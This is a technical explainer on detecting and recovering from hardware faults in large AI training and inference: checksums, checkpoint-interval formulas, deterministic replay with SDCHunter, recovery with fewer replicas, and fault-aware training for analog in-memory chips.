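
### Cheaper protection for a finished model

Huang and colleagues propose four ways to protect a model while it answers questions. The simplest is to generate the first token twice. After processing the prompt, the program runs the prompt's last token through the model again, using the saved KV cache. If the second run produces a different first token, the program discards the work and starts over.

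This method caught 82.2% of the calculation faults that reduced accuracy, and it lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.37%. It mainly missed faults that had corrupted the KV cache, because both attempts used the same cache and could agree on the same wrong token. A wrong weight would also affect both attempts. The method suits yes-or-no questions best, since the first token is the answer. A chatbot that picks its tokens partly at random would produce mismatches even on healthy hardware, so Huang and colleagues recommend the method for deterministic settings.

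They also suggest using checksums only for layers that narrow a row or keep its width, where errors do the most damage. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. They estimated the overhead by counting operations, so the actual slowdown may differ.

A third proposal is to use 8-bit integers in the most sensitive layers. On BoolQ, this raised accuracy from 79.35% to 81.74% when there was a fault, but lowered it from 84.00% to 82.93% when there wasn't. The change therefore improves average accuracy only if faults affect more than about 31% of answers, which is far more than on any usable GPU. It could still make sense for a developer who already wants to use integers to save memory.

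The last proposal is to put more worked examples in the prompt. On ARC, adding ten examples to a prompt that had none raised accuracy with a fault from 78.46% to 81.76%, while accuracy without a fault stayed fairly stable. But longer prompts take more computing time, and too many examples can make the answers worse.

### Comparing the methods

The costs below have different baselines. AEGIS and the repeated steps slow down training, while the two checks on bfloat16 products slow down inference.

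| Method | Errors it can catch | Cost | False alarms | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second device | any error the devices don't share | 100% more computing | none if both use the same order of operations | real defects |
| Checksum on bfloat16 results | large errors in matrix products | 6–13% slower | one per million multiplications, by design | injected faults |
| AEGIS | errors in matrix products, attention and recomputed results | 0.86% slower with sampling | probably 3 of 21 warnings; one confirmed report was a software bug | real defects and injected faults |
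| Size limit from Cauchy–Schwarz | very large errors in matrix products | less than 5% slower | none in fault-free runs | injected faults |
| ReaLM | harmful errors in integer products | less energy than earlier checksum methods | none from rounding | injected faults |
| Repeating suspicious steps | faults that suddenly change the updates | about 1% slower | none in fault-free runs | injected faults |
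| First token twice | calculation errors that change the first token | 3.37% longer wait for the first token | not reported | injected faults |

The last column matters because a check that catches injected faults may miss errors from defective chips. *Calibrating the Checksum* reports that Ma and colleagues tried a float32 checksum on their 15 suspect servers and it flagged only one. Three of the servers had made no errors in the layer-by-layer comparison, so the checksum may have had no errors to detect on them. For the rest, the paper cites Ma and colleagues' explanation that the errors were too small to distinguish from rounding. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect instead that the faults were outside the matrix circuits.

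The faults in ByteDance's eight machines make the second explanation plausible. Three machines had faults in ordinary matrix multiplication or the circuits that perform it, three in attention, one in normalisation and one in memory. An operator who checked only the ordinary matrix products could have missed the other five.

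## How does a training run recover from a faulty machine?

Once a crash or an alarm reveals a fault, the operators must remove the faulty machine from the run and return the model to a sound state. This is fairly simple after a fail-stop fault, because the time of the fault is clear and the latest checkpoint is normally good. After a silent fault, the operators may not know which machine is faulty or which checkpoints contain its errors.

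### How often should a run save its state?

Frequent saves take time away from training, but rare saves mean that each failure destroys more work. Let C be the time that each save stops training, T the time between saves, and M the average time between failures. A failure happens halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys T/2 of work. The share of time lost is about

C/T + T/(2M).

Setting the slope, −C/T² + 1/(2M), to zero gives the best interval:

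T = √(2CM).

The two terms are then equal, and their sum is √(2C/M). J. W. Young published this formula in 1974. J. T. Daly later refined it to include recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains.

Meta's Llama 3 run stopped every 2.78 hours on average, including planned stops. The table uses that figure in the formula and then adds restart time.

| Time per save | Best interval | Time lost, instant restart | Time lost, 1-minute restart | Time lost, 10-minute restart |
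|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 minutes | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| 5 seconds | 5 minutes | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.02 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6% |

A restart takes the same time however often the run saves, so it doesn't affect the interval that minimises lost time. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) instead maximise the share of time spent on useful work, which gives a slightly longer interval. With a failure every hour, 30-second saves and 16-minute restarts, their best interval is 9.2 minutes, compared with 7.7 minutes when minimising lost time.

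Operators don't need to know M precisely. Saving twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the lost time by only a quarter, from 11% to about 14% for one-minute saves, and M would have to be wrong by a factor of four to cause that. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate and save time, so *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) treats the result as a rough estimate. Saves and restarts must also be short compared with M (*Optimal Checkpointing Period*, 2013). On 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. With one-minute saves, the run would then lose about a third of its time even if restarts were instant, and the formula would no longer be accurate.

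### Faster saves and restarts

C includes only the time that training is paused, so a program can reduce C by copying the training state in the background. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe a system called ByteRobust in which each GPU sends its share of the state to another machine's memory when the network would otherwise be idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, a save paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for an ordinary save.

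ByteRobust saves a checkpoint at every training step. A step in a very large run can take about 20 seconds, which is close to the interval the formula gives. Copying the checkpoints in the background slows training by less than 0.9%.

ByteRobust also keeps a few spare machines ready with the software already loaded. It chooses a number that should be enough 99% of the time, which was four for 1,024 machines. Restarts with these spares were up to 11 times faster than when the whole job went back to the scheduler.

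When it isn't obvious which machine is faulty, ByteRobust may remove a whole group of machines that work closely together, perhaps eight when only one or two are faulty. This removes a few good machines, but a longer search would leave thousands of GPUs idle. ByteRobust stores each group's backups outside that group so that removing it doesn't lose the saved state.

Wan and colleagues report that up to 97% of clock time went into productive training during a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs.

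Copies in memory can disappear if a whole rack of machines fails, so some systems also keep copies elsewhere. In *TierCheck* (2026), loading a model with 20 billion parameters took about 5 seconds from a machine's own memory, just under 10 seconds from another machine's memory, and 18 to 20 seconds after a rack failure.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a test on 64 GPUs in which recovery took 88 seconds, even with checkpoints in memory and spares prepared. Setting up the replacement and loading the checkpoint took 35 seconds, and repeating lost work took 53. The paper's system avoids most of this delay if the hardware still works, for example after a temporary network fault. A separate process owns the memory that holds the model, so the model survives when the training program crashes. A standby copy of the program has already set up its connections on the same GPUs and can take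 over.

Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint-based alternatives on clusters of up to 72 GPUs. The time this would save depends on the kind of failure. Kim and colleagues cite 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which such a restart could resolve 73%.

### Continuing with fewer machines

A full restart takes longer as a cluster grows. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The full restart took up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes and each restart took 10, the run would spend only 44% of its time training, and it would have to repeat some of that work.

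One approach divides the cluster into 12 replicas, each with 8,192 GPUs and a full copy of the model. If a machine fails, its replica drops out and the other 11 continue training. When the replica is ready to return, it copies the current state from a healthy replica while the others train on the next batch. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero and receives the same combined gradient as the others, so all 12 copies match again.

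Salpekar and colleagues estimate that each failure would stop the whole run for 3 minutes, followed by 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 replicas. The effective training time would be

(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 ≈ 80%.

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

This figure is a projection from one short test on 98,000 GPUs. In the test, training paused for about 3 minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. The estimate of 3 minutes in total appears to include savings from two fixes that the team hadn't yet tested at full scale. With the measured pauses, the same calculation gives about 72%.

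Losing a replica also leaves fewer examples in each step, which makes the gradient noisier. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three replicas at once, in some cases for thousands of steps. The loss fluctuated more but returned to the level of an uninterrupted run.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar method in a production run on several groups of 8,960 Google chips. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more under the old method, and training then continued at about 97% of normal speed while the failed part recovered. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. About 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks for debugging, so roughly 89% of the time went into steps that advanced the training. *Google's Training Supercomputers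 from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 97% on a measure similar to the 93.4% figure for Gemini 1.0, which trained on a smaller scale.

Reinforcement learning runs can save more time during recovery, because some machines generate answers while others update the model. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that handles failures separately for each role and preserves the answers in progress. It reports an effective training time of 80% on a mathematics task, 20% higher than ByteRobust's.

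### Returning to a clean state after a silent fault

Effective training time doesn't show whether the arithmetic was right. A run could reach 97% while a defective GPU corrupted the model.

If a run saves a checkpoint every T and an error goes unnoticed for a time D, the run has to repeat D + T/2 of work on average. The delay adds the same amount whatever the interval, so *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula remains a good approximation. Saxena and colleagues conclude instead that the interval should be slightly longer than the delay. But their calculation rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so it counts no repeated work from a delay shorter than one interval, which seems to understate the loss.

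Keeping more than one checkpoint is sensible. If a training run saves one every 18 minutes and an error goes unnoticed for five hours, the latest 16 or 17 could all be corrupt.

Finding the bad machine can take more computing than repeating the training. For a defect that visibly affects the loss in one step out of 1,000, Zheng and colleagues estimate that retraining would take about 1.5% of the computing needed for the full run, while finding the faulty GPU by repeated runs would take 29%. For a defect visible in one step out of 10,000, the search would take nearly three times as much computing as the full run.

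ByteRobust narrows the search by testing machines in groups. Suppose 24 machines are numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, each group of four consecutive machines repeats a smaller version of the training job, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second round groups machines by their remainder after division by 6, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the suspect because it is the only one in both failed groups.

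This two-round method works if only one machine is faulty and its error appears in both rounds. Lei and colleagues ran a small training job 50 times on a GPU with a known defect, and the loss went wrong in only one run. At that rate, the error would appear in both rounds about once in 2,500 attempts. Wan and colleagues needed the method for only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs, but silent faults can take much longer to resolve than visible ones. ByteRobust took an average of 10 seconds to resolve a GPU memory error and 71 minutes to resolve a NaN, which can come from silent corruption.

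Google finds faulty chips faster by immediately repeating any suspicious step and comparing checksums from each chip. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats, or about one step in 6,700 overall, revealed real hardware corruption. Google says it now identifies chips with intermittent faults within minutes of their first errors, whereas on earlier runs this could take many hours.

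### Why it is hard to get the same bits twice

Replaying part of a training run can expose a faulty GPU only if healthy GPUs produce identical results, which requires them to add numbers in the same order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first avoids this rounding and gives the correct answer, 1.

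Many GPU operations add numbers in whatever order their parallel parts finish, so even a single GPU may not repeat a result exactly. When GPUs combine their gradients, the order of the additions also depends on the route, which the communication software chooses based on the available connections. If a network card fails, the software may choose a different route and get a slightly different sum. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job on five network layouts, and the losses differed by enough to make silent faults hard to recognise.

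Replaying the job on a smaller cluster would save money but change the results, because the software divides the work differently and uses different GPU programs. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, moving between 64 and 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

ByteDance fixes the random seeds, the GPU programs and the communication routes. Its engineers also rewrote some operations to always add numbers in the same order. These settings stay on throughout production training, so a later replay can follow the original calculation exactly. The settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The change in step time doesn't include the engineers' work, and fixed routes could presumably slow a run whose network is damaged.

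Salpekar and colleagues use a more limited version at Meta. They repeat the same training on individual servers and look for checkpoints that differ from the rest. They also switch off some attention optimisations.

### How SDCHunter finds the GPU

SDCHunter is the diagnosis system that Zheng and colleagues built on this deterministic training. It compares results at the boundaries between pipeline stages, the successive sets of GPUs that hold different layers of a model. The search works as follows:

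1. After a loss spike or an unexplained crash, SDCHunter reloads a recent checkpoint and divides the copies of the model into two halves.
2. Both halves train on the same batches for fewer than 100 steps.
3. Whenever a stage passes numbers to its neighbour, the system computes a hash of them, a short code that almost certainly changes if any number changes. It then compares the hashes from the two halves.
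4. If two copies disagree and there is no majority, a third copy on spare healthy machines repeats the calculation to show which one is wrong.
5. The job drops the machines in the faulty copy and resumes from the latest verified checkpoint.
6. Separately from the job, the suspect machines and a healthy set repeat the faulty step. SDCHunter now compares a hash of every intermediate result, and the first mismatch identifies the operation and the GPU.
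7. Engineers confirm the defect with hardware tests and many repeats of the workload that exposed it.

Suppose there are eight copies with four stages each, and copies 2 and 6 receive the same batch. If their hashes agree after the first two stages but differ after the third, one of the two copies has a fault in its third stage. SDCHunter compares the two halves only with each other, so it doesn't matter that each is smaller than the original job. The arrangement of GPUs within each copy stays the same.

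The first replay adds about 3% to the running time, with measurements between 1.1% and 3.9% on 128 and 512 GPUs. Checking the result of every operation would add 684%, so SDCHunter makes this detailed comparison only on the suspect group and its healthy reference. Heavy monitoring can also hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing inside the chips.

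By mid-2026, SDCHunter had been used in 40 incidents at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues report that training resumes within an hour of isolating the suspect group, and that finding and confirming the defective GPU takes less than an hour, down from several days. They are less clear about how long the isolation takes, though in one place they say "within hours".

In tests based on production data, SDCHunter found every GPU confirmed to be defective, but the tests couldn't count GPUs whose defects nobody had found. It detected 91% of artificially injected errors. A replay of 100 steps can easily miss a rare fault. If an error appears in 0.01% of steps, the replay would expose it only about 1% of the time. The system also needs at least one healthy copy for comparison, because it can't detect an error when every copy produces the same wrong result.

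SDCHunter starts searching only after a visible failure. Most of the silent incidents that ByteDance's online detector found caused none, so they probably would not have prompted a replay.

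## Can a network be trained to work with broken parts?

Removing a defective GPU makes sense when thousands of healthy ones remain. But some experimental chips, built to save energy, store every weight with a slight error. These chips have no healthy part to switch to, so the model has to tolerate the errors.

Many engineers have long expected neural networks to degrade gracefully, losing accuracy gradually as parts fail, because a network spreads its knowledge over many units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. The comparison with the brain made the idea attractive. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) notes that losing a few neurons in a brain rarely has a visible effect.

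Early tests were less encouraging. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* (1990) used the example of character recognition and concluded that a network tolerates faults only after suitable training. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* found that fault tolerance differed markedly between two types of network and depended even on the starting parameters. It also tried Séquin and Clay's 1990 proposal to make randomly chosen parts fail from time to time during training. This could improve fault tolerance dramatically.

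### Why spare units are not enough

Suppose the help desk uses a small network to predict whether a caller needs a technician. For one type of call, the right output is 1, and ten units in the last layer each have a value of 1. The network can give one of these units a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, or it can give all ten a weight of 0.1. Both versions produce the right output, so their ordinary loss is the same. If one unit fails and its value drops to 0, the output of the second version falls to 0.9, while the output of the first falls to 0 if the failed unit is the one with a weight of 1.

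Many training programs add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which would favour the second version because its sum is 0.1 rather than 1. But the penalty can spread weight only among units that respond to the same thing. If only one unit detects angry callers, the network depends on that unit however many others it has.

### How many units can fail?

Write the output as Σwᵢyᵢ, where each unit's value yᵢ lies between 0 and 1. If f units fall silent, the output loses f terms of this sum, so it changes by at most

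f × max|wᵢyᵢ| ≤ f × w_max,

where w_max is the largest weight. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, use this to work out how many failures a network can survive. If its error is normally at most ε′ and the user can accept ε, it can lose any f units as long as

f ≤ (ε − ε′)/w_max.

With a normal error of 0.04, an acceptable error of 0.10 and a largest weight of 0.02, the network can lose any three units.

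If each unit is replaced with k identical copies, each with 1/k of the original outgoing weight, losing one copy does only 1/k as much damage. With k = 10, the network can lose 30 units instead of 3, but it also has ten times as many units, so the share it can lose in the worst case is the same.

Copies are more useful against random failures. Suppose 50 units with a weight of 0.02 all respond with 1, and each fails independently 5% of the time. The output falls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Ten copies of each unit reduce the standard deviation to 0.010. The average fall is still 0.05, but dividing the output by 0.95 corrects it.

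A failure in an earlier layer can grow on its way to the output. Let each layer have N units and a largest incoming weight of w, and let K be the steepest slope of the function that each unit applies. An error in every unit of one layer can then be up to KNw times as large in the next. If f units fail in layer l of L, the output changes by at most about

f × C × w_max × (KNw)^(L−l),

where C is the largest error in a single unit's value (1 for a silent unit). The full theorem allows for layers of different sizes and for failures in several layers at once.

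In a three-layer network with K = 1/4, N = 100, w = 0.1 and w_max = 0.02, each layer can multiply an error by 2.5, so losing one unit changes the output by up to 0.02 if the unit is in the last layer and 0.125 if it is in the first. With ten layers, the limit for a first-layer unit is about 76, which is too large to be useful for an output between 0 and 1.

The worst case requires every error to push in the same direction. If the weights have random signs, the errors partly cancel, and a typical error shrinks at each layer to about K√N·w = 0.25 times its previous size. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, accept that a worst-case bound may be too pessimistic for the average case. But an engineer can calculate the bound from the weights alone, whereas testing every way of losing 10 units out of 300 would take more than 10¹⁸ trials.

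If a failed unit can send any value, C has no limit and no network can tolerate even one such unit. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, likewise found that a failed unit can do much more harm than a silent one. A cap on activations, like the one in Ranger, gives C a limit. (These bounds are for plain layered networks, without the normalisation that dampens some errors in language models.)

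### Practising with faults

Fault-aware training changes the ordinary training step as follows:

1. Draw a random fault pattern, such as a set of dead units or a small error for every weight.
2. Apply it to a temporary copy of the weights and compute the loss with the damaged copy.
3. Compute the gradient and use it to update the clean weights.
4. Draw a new pattern for the next step.

This gives the network a reason to spread its work. In the example with ten units, suppose each unit fails with probability p. The expected squared error is

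[1 − (1 − p)Σwᵢ]² + p(1 − p)Σwᵢ².

If each of ten units fails independently with probability p = 0.1 and their weights add up to 1, the expected squared error is 0.10 when one unit has all the weight and 0.019 when all ten share it equally. If the faults are instead small random errors with variance σ² in every weight, the expected loss is approximately the clean loss plus ½σ² times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Training with these errors therefore favours weights around which the loss is fairly flat.

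In *A learning algorithm for fault tolerant feedforward neural networks*, Nait-Charif and Ito estimate in each training cycle how much losing each weight would change the output, then reduce the weight whose loss would change it most. They choose which weight to protect without drawing random faults.

Dropout, a common training method, also switches off random units. Its usual purpose is to prevent overfitting, and all the units work again when training ends. Fault-aware training is instead meant to simulate the faults that will occur in the finished model. Dropout may help a network tolerate dead units, but it doesn't train the network to handle a unit stuck at its maximum.

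If engineers have a map of one chip's permanent defects, they can retrain the model with those defects held fixed, so that the other weights compensate. The retrained model fits that chip exactly, but a factory that ships 10,000 chips would need 10,000 retraining runs. Retraining also doesn't help a system that has to keep working when a part fails, and El Mhamdi and Guerraoui rule it out for uses such as flight control.

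Moving weights away from broken memory cells takes less computation than retraining. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so engineers can swap two units, along with all their weights, without changing what the network computes. If a memory cell stuck at zero would erase a weight of 0.9, a swap might put a weight of 0.02 there instead. But each swap moves a whole row or column, so it may put another important weight on a different bad cell. Engineers can't use either method to prepare for errors that change each time the chip stores the weights.

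### Chips that calculate with electric currents

Analog in-memory computing has this problem. An ordinary chip spends much of its time and energy moving weights between memory and processor. An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell (how easily current flows through it) and does the calculation in the memory itself. The inputs arrive as voltages. Each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire. With 0.2 and 0.1 volts across cells of 10 and 20 microsiemens, the wire carries 2 + 2 = 4 microamperes, which is the weighted sum of the inputs.

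The result is only approximate. Storing a weight leaves a small error that lasts until the chip rewrites the cell, and reading it adds fresh noise. Some cells get stuck. In phase-change memory, a common choice for these chips, conductance also drifts downwards, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it falls in proportion to t^(−0.05), a cell loses about 34% between the first second and the first hour, and about 36% of the rest by the end of the first year. Multiplying the outputs by a constant can't fully correct this, because cells drift at different rates.

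In *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) simulated such a chip, with noise levels calibrated to real phase-change hardware. They retrained 11 networks with up to 108 million parameters without defect maps, so that one version of each network would suit any chip of that design. The table gives the percentage test errors for four of the networks.

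| Network | Ordinary computer | After 1 hour, not retrained | After 1 hour, retrained | After 1 year, not retrained | After 1 year, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-16 (small photographs) | 20.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 29.4 | 21.3 |
| ResNet-18 (larger photographs) | 30.5 | 47.9 | 32.2 | 55.0 | 35.3 |
| DenseNet-121 (larger photographs) | 25.6 | 47.4 | 28.2 | 59.8 | 36.1 |
| RNN-T (speech) | 11.8 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 29.1 | 13.3 |

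Rasch and colleagues considered a network successful if it lost less than 1% of the gap between its original accuracy and that of random guessing. Five of the 11 networks met this standard after an hour. Recurrent networks, which process speech or text in sequence, did best, and large image networks did worst. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 would have met the standard if the memory noise had been reduced in a few sensitive layers. DenseNet-121 would have needed less noise in more than half of its parameters.

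### Retraining a language model for analog chips

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. They didn't have the original training data, so they had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text. They then trained a noisy copy of each to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities. In a smaller trial on web text, a model trained on the text alone scored about eight points lower than one trained to imitate the original.

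At each step the program adds an error to every weight W in a column of the matrix:

W + γ × (largest weight in the column) × τ,

where τ is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance 1, and γ is about 0.02 to 0.03. After the update, it clips weights that are far from zero. Suppose most weights in a column are about 0.1 and one is 1. The chip has to fit the largest weight into its range, so with γ = 0.03 the noise is 0.03, or 30% of a typical weight. Clipping the large weight to 0.3 reduces the noise to 9%. Büchel and colleagues found that clipping helped language models more than the added noise did, and that the two together worked best.

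The models ran in simulation, with errors based on measurements from a 64-core phase-change chip. The averages cover nine tests. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier.

| Accuracy (%) | Phi-3-mini, average | Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 70.0 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Original, chip noise | 62.0 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
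| Retrained, no noise | 68.4 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Retrained, chip noise | 66.2 | 71.4 | 40.9 | 30.8 |

Retraining recovered about half of the average loss in both models. That figure slightly understates the benefit, because the retrained models also had to round their inputs and outputs to 8 bits and the originals didn't. Retraining also made results more consistent. Over ten random draws of the noise, the standard deviation of Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score fell from 8.1 points to 1.0, so a buyer would be less likely to get a chip that performs unusually badly.

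Noise can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of them without noise and 73% with it, while the retrained version refused about 81% either way. Noise slightly raised the original Llama model's refusal rate, but the results varied a lot between draws of the noise.

Retraining Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 older GPUs, or about 22,000 GPU-hours. That may be worthwhile for a chip that adds noise to every answer, but probably not for an ordinary GPU, where faults affect very few answers.

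Another approach needs less training because it leaves the stored weights alone and trains a small correction beside them. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in memory computing using low rank adapters* does this with low-rank adapters, which are products of two narrow matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 0.4% as many numbers to train. But introducing noise late in training may be less effective. When Büchel and colleagues prepared RoBERTa, an older language model, for noise only during its final training on each task, it averaged 83.3 on the noisy chip. Including noise in the earlier general training raised this to 85.2, close to the original model's 86.0 without noise.

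If the adapter is also stored in analog cells, small updates can get lost. Suppose a cell has 20 levels between −1 and 1, so neighbouring levels are about 0.105 apart. An update of 0.01 is too small to move the cell to the next level. The method in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) saves such updates until they add up to a change the cell can store. This substantially improved training of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, including in set-ups with only 20 levels.

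A different kind of model may also need less protection. An ordinary language model can't take back a wrong token, whereas a diffusion language model starts with masked text and refines it over several rounds. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as ordinary ones. They ran their measurements partly on a cluster of 16 analog chips. They attribute the difference to diffusion models committing to each token later, and rule out the simpler explanation that noise averages out over the rounds.

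The evidence doesn't yet extend to the largest models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog computing studies tested language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, well below the usual size of a mixture-of-experts model.

### Practising for the wrong faults

Someone has to choose the distribution of faults used in training, and it may not match the faults on real chips. Training finds weights that do well on average under the chosen distribution, but the user needs them to do well on the real chips. For example, Büchel and colleagues trained with normally distributed errors. No value of γ makes that distribution produce a cell stuck at its maximum while the cells around it work normally.

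Training for the wrong failure rate increases the expected error. The table uses the earlier example of ten units that should add up to 1. Their weights are equal and minimise the expected squared error at the failure rate used in training.

| Failure rate in training | Error if no units fail | Error if 10% fail | Error if 30% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.019 | 0.111 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.079 |
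| 30% | 0.137 | 0.071 | 0.041 |

Training for a 30% failure rate makes the weights larger to compensate for those that will be lost. If every unit works, the weights are too large, and the output is 1.37 instead of 1. Training for far more faults than occur can therefore give worse results than training for none.

Some of the language models were prepared for a different type of error from the one they were tested on. LLM-QAT, which Büchel and colleagues used for comparison, trains a model to work with weights rounded to 4 bits. Rounding always changes a given weight in the same way, so the model can adapt to those particular errors. With chip noise added, the LLM-QAT version of Phi-3-mini fell from 65.7% to 60.6%, slightly below the original model under the same noise. The SpinQuant version, which was prepared for rounding without retraining, fell from 63.3% to 28.7%. The model trained with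 random noise lost only 2.2 points.

That model's training noise also differed from the real chip's errors, which are larger in cells with higher conductance, while the training noise had the same size for every weight in a column. The model also beat LLM-QAT by 7 points on noise measured from resistive RAM, another type of memory, and by 16 and 21 points when Büchel and colleagues multiplied the phase-change noise by 1.5 and 2. A wide lead can partly reflect the collapse of the other model. Training with random noise seems to transfer well between chips whose errors are small and affect nearly every weight.

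It is less clear that such training prepares a model for a few large errors. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, studied a network that adds up several stored weights for each input and shares them between similar inputs. More sharing made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum. The likely reason is that when an output is the sum of g weights, losing one removes only about 1/g of it, whereas a weight stuck at its maximum adds the same large error whatever g is and affects more inputs as sharing increases.

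Rasch and colleagues found a similar difference when they added stuck cells to networks that had trained without them. Even the most sensitive network could tolerate 0.27% of cells stuck at zero before losing 1% of its accuracy, and some recurrent networks could tolerate 3–4%. But when cells were stuck at their maximum or at random values, as few as 0.02%, or about 52 cells in a 512 by 512 array, noticeably harmed some large image networks.

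The size of the errors probably explains most of the gap. If a typical weight is a quarter of the maximum, a cell stuck at zero causes an error of about a quarter of the range, and a cell stuck at the maximum causes an error of about three quarters. The variances of independent errors add up, so one cell stuck at the maximum does about as much damage as nine stuck at zero.

A general guarantee doesn't help here. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its averages under P and Q differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. But if Q never includes stuck cells and nearly every real chip has some, this distance is close to 1, so the guarantee allows almost any difference in average loss.

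Engineers could include stuck cells in the training faults, at a rate measured on real chips, and then test the model on fault types left out of training. They can also change the hardware. Rasch and colleagues suggest storing each weight in several pairs of cells, which applies the idea of k copies to a single weight. With four pairs, a stuck cell affects only a quarter of the weight, but the array needs four times as many cells.
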